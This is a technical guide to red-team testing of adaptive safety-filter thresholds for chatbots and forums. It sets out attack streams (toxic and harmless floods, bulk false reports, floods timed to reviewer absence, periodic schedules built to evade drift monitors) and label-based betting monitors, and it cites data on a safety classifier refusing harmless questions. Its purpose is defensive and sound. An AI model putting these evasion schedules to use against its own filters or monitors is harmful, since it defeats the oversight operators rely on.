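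Outsiders can measure some errors. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* counts how often Fable 5 refused harmless exam questions, but warns that the results are a snapshot because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in tests affected by its safeguards. If the lower score counts every blocked question as wrong, the safeguards blocked about four in ten questions.

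Repeating such tests every week would show whether the number of false alarms on those questions changes, but not why. Misses are harder for outside testers to measure, because they would have to send harmful prompts, and repeated violations could make the filter stricter for their accounts.

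## How to test an adaptive threshold under attack

Nobody seems to have published an attack on a language-model filter's threshold while the threshold is adapting, so operators who rely on an adaptive threshold have to test it themselves. The test requires recorded traffic, the classifier's scores and a copy of the update rule, but not live users.

### Write down the limits first

The engineer first writes down limits on the attacker's share of inputs, control over error reports, knowledge of the system and time to attack. For a chatbot filter that screens 100,000 prompts a day, the attacker might supply up to 2% of each day's prompts, file up to 50 false reports a day, know the classifier and the update rule, and continue for ten days.

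A test needs to state the time span over which it measures the hostile share of traffic. Two thousand hostile prompts are 2% of this filter's daily traffic, but they are two thirds of an hour's traffic if they all arrive in a quiet hour with 1,000 honest prompts.

The engineer also has to specify what the filter should achieve against this attacker, for example that τ stays within 0.05 of its attack-free value and returns to it within two days. A test that checks only whether τ stays between 0 and 1 would pass the forum filter, even though 53 false reports pushed its τ to 0.

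### Run three copies of the filter

Each test runs three copies of the filter on the same recorded traffic. One copy adapts and receives the attack, one adapts but is not attacked, and one receives the attack but keeps a fixed threshold. If the two adaptive copies process the same ordinary inputs in the same order, any difference between them comes from the attack.

The engineer then measures:

- **Largest drift:** the greatest distance between τ in the attacked copy and τ in the clean one.
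- **Harmful inputs passed:** the number beyond what the clean copy lets through, with the attacker's inputs and other people's counted separately.
- **Harmless inputs blocked:** the false-alarm rate φ, overall and for each group of users.
- **Smallest hostile share that succeeds:** found by lowering the share until the attack no longer breaks the promise.
- **Recovery time:** the time from the last hostile input or report until τ is back within, say, 0.01 of the clean copy and stays there.

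Groups matter because an average can hide a large increase in one of them. If φ rises from 1% to 9% for people who write in a dialect used by 5% of users, the overall figure rises only from 1% to 1.4%.

Comparison with the fixed-threshold copy shows whether adapting is worth the risk. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting models that corrected themselves after each result with frozen versions of the same models. When results arrived only as they would in practice, the frozen version did better in 29 of 30 comparisons. But a fixed threshold can also look good simply because the recorded traffic never changes, so the engineer should add streams in which traffic changes without an attack.

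### Clamps and speed limits, worked by hand

Suppose the chatbot filter blocks prompts that score in the top 1% of the last day's traffic, which normally puts the threshold τ at 0.50. The 1,000 prompts it blocks each day have scores spread evenly from 0.50 to 1, and half of them are harmful. Then an attacker sends prompts that all score 1, and these make up 2% of the traffic.

After six hours, the one-day window contains 500 flood prompts. They use up half the quota of 1,000, so τ rises to 0.75. After twelve hours, the flood uses up the whole quota and τ reaches 1. The filter now blocks little except the flood, and it lets through the 500 harmful prompts a day that it used to stop.

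Two simple limits reduce the damage. A speed limit caps how fast τ can move, here at 0.01 a day. A clamp keeps τ within a fixed range, here 0.45 to 0.55.

Both cause problems when traffic truly changes. Suppose there is no attack, but a new version of the classifier scores every prompt 0.20 lower, so τ should fall from 0.50 to 0.30. Until it does, the filter misses harmful prompts it would have caught before. The table compares this change with a ten-day flood, assuming the operator deletes the flood from the window on day ten.

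| Rule | Highest τ in the flood | Days to return | Extra harmful prompts passed because of the flood | Extra harmful prompts passed after the real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 200 a day, indefinitely |
| Top 1%, no limits | 1.00 | 0 | about 4,900 | at most 200 in all |
| Speed limit of 0.01 a day | 0.60 | 10 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 in all |
| Clamp at 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | about 500 | 150 a day, indefinitely |

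If nobody deletes the flood, τ takes a day to return under the rule without limits and almost twelve days under the rule with the speed limit. With the speed limit, τ keeps rising after the attack ends, until most of the flood has left the window.

The speed limit slows the drift but hardly changes how much traffic the attacker needs. Without limits, a flood of just over 0.1% of traffic, or about 100 prompts a day, breaks the guarantee that τ stays within 0.05. With the speed limit, the same flood breaks it after five days. An operator who expects to notice an attack within ten days and can tolerate a drift of 0.05 should therefore set the limit at 0.005 a day, and accept that the threshold would then take 40 days to follow the real change.

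The limit needn't be the same in both directions. If τ could rise by only 0.01 a day but fall by 0.10, it would return from 0.60 in one day and follow the real change in two days. This asymmetry suits a filter that blocks a fixed share, because tightening one takes a very large number of bland inputs, but not a filter corrected by error reports, which a few dozen false reports of misses can tighten. Clamping that second kind of filter also removes its long-run guarantee on misses, as clipping does.

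Someone also has to be responsible for changing the clamp's range when traffic moves outside it, and an attacker may try to persuade that person to change it.

### Eight attack streams

A toxic flood is only one way to move a threshold, so the table gives one test stream for each main failure mode. Testers can skip the streams that depend on error reports if the filter never uses such reports.

| Attack | Stream to run | Main thing to measure |
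|---|---|---|
| Toxic flood | Blatant inputs scoring near 1, at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of traffic | Other people's harmful inputs that pass |
| Harmless flood | Bland inputs scoring near 0, up to half of all traffic | Harmless inputs blocked, by group |
| Slow ramp | Clean traffic, then inputs just below τ whose share rises steadily | Drift by the time any alarm goes off |
| Easy catches, then hard cases | Hundreds of blatant items, then items scoring slightly above the original τ | Number of hard cases that pass in a row |
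| Hidden misses | Half of all reported misses deleted or changed to catches | True miss rate beside the reported one |
| False alarms reported in bulk | Many accounts reporting that correct blocks were mistakes | Whether the filter stops blocking, and whether it recovers |
| Attack timed to the review delay | Disguised items sent when reviewers go home, with all reports arriving the next morning | How far τ overshoots after the reports arrive |
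| Alternation | Toxic and bland floods, or easy catches and hard cases, taking turns | Size of the swings in τ |

Sandoval and Topcu's test is a usable template for the slow ramp. They ran 2,000 clean items, then raised the share of new harmful material evenly from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. They also built streams of harmless items that the classifier wrongly blocked, which their monitor detected at a share of 5.7%. Their material didn't react to the filter, so an engineer testing a threshold should recompute the attacker's scores as τ moves.

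In the test of hidden misses, the engineer has to measure the true miss rate using their own labels, because the filter's statistics will show the target rate throughout. To test the review delay, the engineer should replay the real delays instead of using their average, because a two-hour average may hide the fact that no one reviews anything on weekends.

Tests that switch an attack on and off need to do so at several speeds, because a single speed can miss an oscillation. Suppose the 2% flood against the unlimited chatbot filter alternates between twelve hours on and twelve hours off. After the first twelve hours, the one-day window always contains 1,000 flood prompts, so τ stays near 1, even though the attacker sends half as many prompts as in a continuous flood. If the flood runs every other day instead, τ swings between 0.50 and 1.

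### Drift that a monitor cannot detect

The twelve-hour flood also escapes a monitor that compares today's traffic with yesterday's, since any 24 hours contain the same amount of it. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which changes such monitors miss. With unlimited data, a monitor that compares the mixture of traffic in two windows fails to detect a change if, and only if, both windows contain the same mixture at every comparison. What this allows depends on the windows:

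- Two adjacent sliding windows miss any pattern that repeats once per window length.
- A sliding window compared with a fixed reference misses such a pattern if its average also matches the reference.
- A sliding window compared with a growing reference misses any changes during the initial reference period, provided that traffic afterwards stays constant at that period's average.

To build a test stream, an engineer can write one equation for each pair of windows the monitor compares, requiring the average hostile share to be the same in both. Any solution in which the share varies over time is an attack schedule that the monitor can be expected to miss.

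Hinder and colleagues built such streams with 1,000 data points and used a standard statistical test to compare windows of 100 points. A small p-value means that the windows differ more than chance would explain. On the repeating pattern, the smallest p-value that two sliding windows produced anywhere in the stream was usually between 0.27 and 0.39, too high to trigger an alarm. When the reference window had 150 points instead, the p-value was 0.00. The theory correctly predicted the outcome for 24 of the 25 combinations of stream and monitor.

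These attacks can be detected on their first day, when the traffic differs from the previous day's, but an attacker can hide the start by building the flood up slowly. A clean frozen reference is harder to fool. An attacker who can only add inputs can't make the average match a reference that contains none of them, and has to keep the hostile share small enough to pass for chance.

Using two window lengths also helps. A pattern invisible to both 24-hour and 17-hour sliding windows must repeat every 24 hours and every 17 hours, so it must repeat every hour. Hinder and colleagues note that some detectors instead look for any change within a single window, and that such repeating patterns don't defeat them.

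None of this helps if the attacker's inputs look like everyone else's. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who preserve the statistical profile of legitimate payments while changing the fraud, a change that only labels can reveal.

### How many labels it takes

In a test stream the engineer knows which inputs are harmful. On live traffic, people have to find out, and a low miss rate takes a lot of labels to measure. Suppose the operator wants to tell a miss rate of 2% from the intended 1%, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the higher rate. The usual approximation for the number of labeled harmful items is

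n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 800.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. An exact calculation gives just over 900, because misses come in whole numbers. Telling 1.5% from 1% takes about 2,800.

A reviewer has to find the 800 harmful items in a random sample of all traffic, including what passed. On the forum, where one comment in ten is toxic, that requires about 8,000 labels, as many as all the comments posted in eight days. In the chatbot example, where one prompt in 200 is harmful, it requires about 160,000. Checking ten user groups separately takes about ten times as much work.

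Machine labels can reduce this a little. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to label many items, then use a few human labels to estimate and subtract its average error. The resulting estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the second model is, as long as people label a random sample correctly.

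In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, with one human label and 15 machine labels at each step. The average error since the start passed its limit at about step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. Adding machine labels moved it to between steps 450 and 509, depending on the labeling model, which saved at most 15% of the human labels. Because the method uses the average since the start, a long clean record would delay the alarm further.

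### Why daily checks need a different test

The calculation above is valid only if the operator looks at the data once. An operator who runs a test on new data every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. If the operator instead retests the same set of labels as it grows, the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly but still approaches 100% if the checks never end, as *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) explains.

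A betting test stays valid however often someone looks. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed the version used here. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each reviewed harmful item, that the filter missed it. After each item,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(x − 0.01)],

where x is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The size of the bet, λ, can be anything from 0 to 100. It may depend on earlier results but not on x.

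If the chance of a miss is m, wealth is multiplied on average by 1 + λ(m − 0.01). This factor is at most 1 when m is at most 1%, so no betting strategy makes money on average while the filter meets that limit.

Suppose the gambler stops betting once they have $20, and let q be the probability that this happens by a given day. Wealth can't be negative, so the expected wealth on that day is at least 20q dollars, and it is at most the initial $1. Therefore q is at most 1/20, or 5%. This holds for every day, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The operator can check after every item and raise the alarm at $20.

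This is Ville's inequality. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates it with a series of fair bets, in which the probability of ever doubling your money is at most one half.

The best constant bet for detecting a miss rate of 2% is λ ≈ 1.01, which doubles the gambler's wealth after each miss and reduces it by about 1% after each catch. If the miss rate is 2% from the start, the alarm comes after a little over 800 reviewed harmful items on average, about the same as for the single test. If an attack has pushed the rate to 10%, the alarm comes after about 55 items on average.

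An attacker could exploit this test by waiting, because the gambler loses money while the filter works well. After 1,000 items at a miss rate of exactly 1%, wealth has typically fallen to about $0.04, and detecting a rise to 2% then takes about 1,600 further items instead of 800. Timans, Verma and colleagues likewise found in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) that later changes take longer to detect. The operator can restart the gambler with $1 every month, but must then raise the alarm level from $20 to $240 to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole year.

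An attacker can distort this test, as well as the threshold, by submitting blatant items that the filter easily catches. About 68 such catches cancel the gain from one miss. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the limit on false alarms holds even if an adversary sees each bet before deciding what comes next, as long as the chance of a miss stays within its own limit. They don't guarantee an alarm when an adversary tries to prevent one. The operator could limit how many items from one account enter the sample, or run a separate test for items that score near τ.

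The limit in the formula should also be higher than the filter's target. A filter corrected by true reports, with a 1% target and a step size of 0.05, may make up to 21 more misses than its target allows, and five misses in a row turn $1 into $32. An operator with a 1% target could test whether the miss rate exceeds 2%.

Before relying on any monitor, the engineer should run it on many clean streams and count how many trigger at least one alarm. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a suitable protocol with 250 simulated streams, each with 50 batches of 500 items and 50 human labels per batch. With 250 streams, the measured false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points if the true rate is 5%.

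### When adapting hides the evidence

A monitor that watches an adaptive filter's errors has a further problem, because the filter adapts to remove those errors. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (*The Blind Spot Paradox*, 2026) studied a classifier made of many decision trees that keep learning and replace themselves when outdated. A separate monitor added up the classifier's excess errors and raised an alarm when the total reached a limit.

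The monitor detected none of 100 sudden changes that each raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, because the classifier recovered before the monitor's total reached its limit of 50. When the researchers stopped the classifier from replacing trees but let it keep learning, the monitor detected 49. With the limit lowered to 25, the monitor missed 8% of the 33-point increases but 96% of 50-point increases, because the classifier adapted faster to the larger change.

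A missed alarm may not matter much if the classifier really has recovered. But a threshold can recover on one measure by getting worse on another. After the flood of disguised toxic comments on the forum, for example, a monitor that tracks only missed toxic comments would raise no alarm while the filter blocked many harmless comments.

The operator should therefore also monitor φ and the errors that the old fixed threshold would have made. Tracking those errors needs no extra labels, because the software can compare each reviewed item's score with the old τ. Han and colleagues found the same advantage in forecasting, where a frozen model's errors stayed high after a lasting change that the adaptive model had adjusted to.

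Their study also shows that a proof can easily stop applying. They used a related betting test, which assumes that the order of the scores carries no information. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. In simulations with no harmful change, this overlap alone raised false alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 runs to 58 or 59. An operator who feeds a betting test the miss rate over the last seven days, updated daily, would create a similar overlap, and should instead count each reviewed item once.

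The betting test should use the decisions the filter actually made, at whatever τ it was using. Timans and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers each threshold over time but not a strategy that chooses among them, such as running one test for each of 20 possible thresholds and switching to whichever looks best.

### What a passed test leaves open

If a filter survives 100 randomly generated attack streams, the engineer can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 3% of streams generated in the same way. This bound doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose streams at random and need only one that works.

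The smallest share of hostile inputs that succeeded in the tests is an upper estimate of what an attacker needs, since a better attack may need less. Image classifiers that adapt to each batch, for example, looked fairly safe until researchers designed stronger attacks within the same limits. Where there is a proof that drift is bounded, the bound limits how much worse an untried attack could be.

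A monitor that hasn't raised an alarm doesn't prove that the miss rate is low either, because the gambler may not have seen enough items. To show that the rate is below 2%, the operator has to reverse the bets, so that catches make money and misses lose it. If the true rate is a steady 1%, reaching $20 this way takes about 960 reviewed items. Even then, the conclusion holds in the future only if the traffic and the filter stay the same.

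Replaying recorded traffic doesn't show how users would react to the filter. Users whose harmless prompts are blocked will rephrase them, complain or leave, and each of these changes the data used to adjust the threshold. An engineer can simulate some of this, or run the new rule beside the live one for a few weeks without letting it block anything. A change to the classifier, the window, the limits on τ or the reviewers' working hours can invalidate the test results, so the tests belong in the release process.
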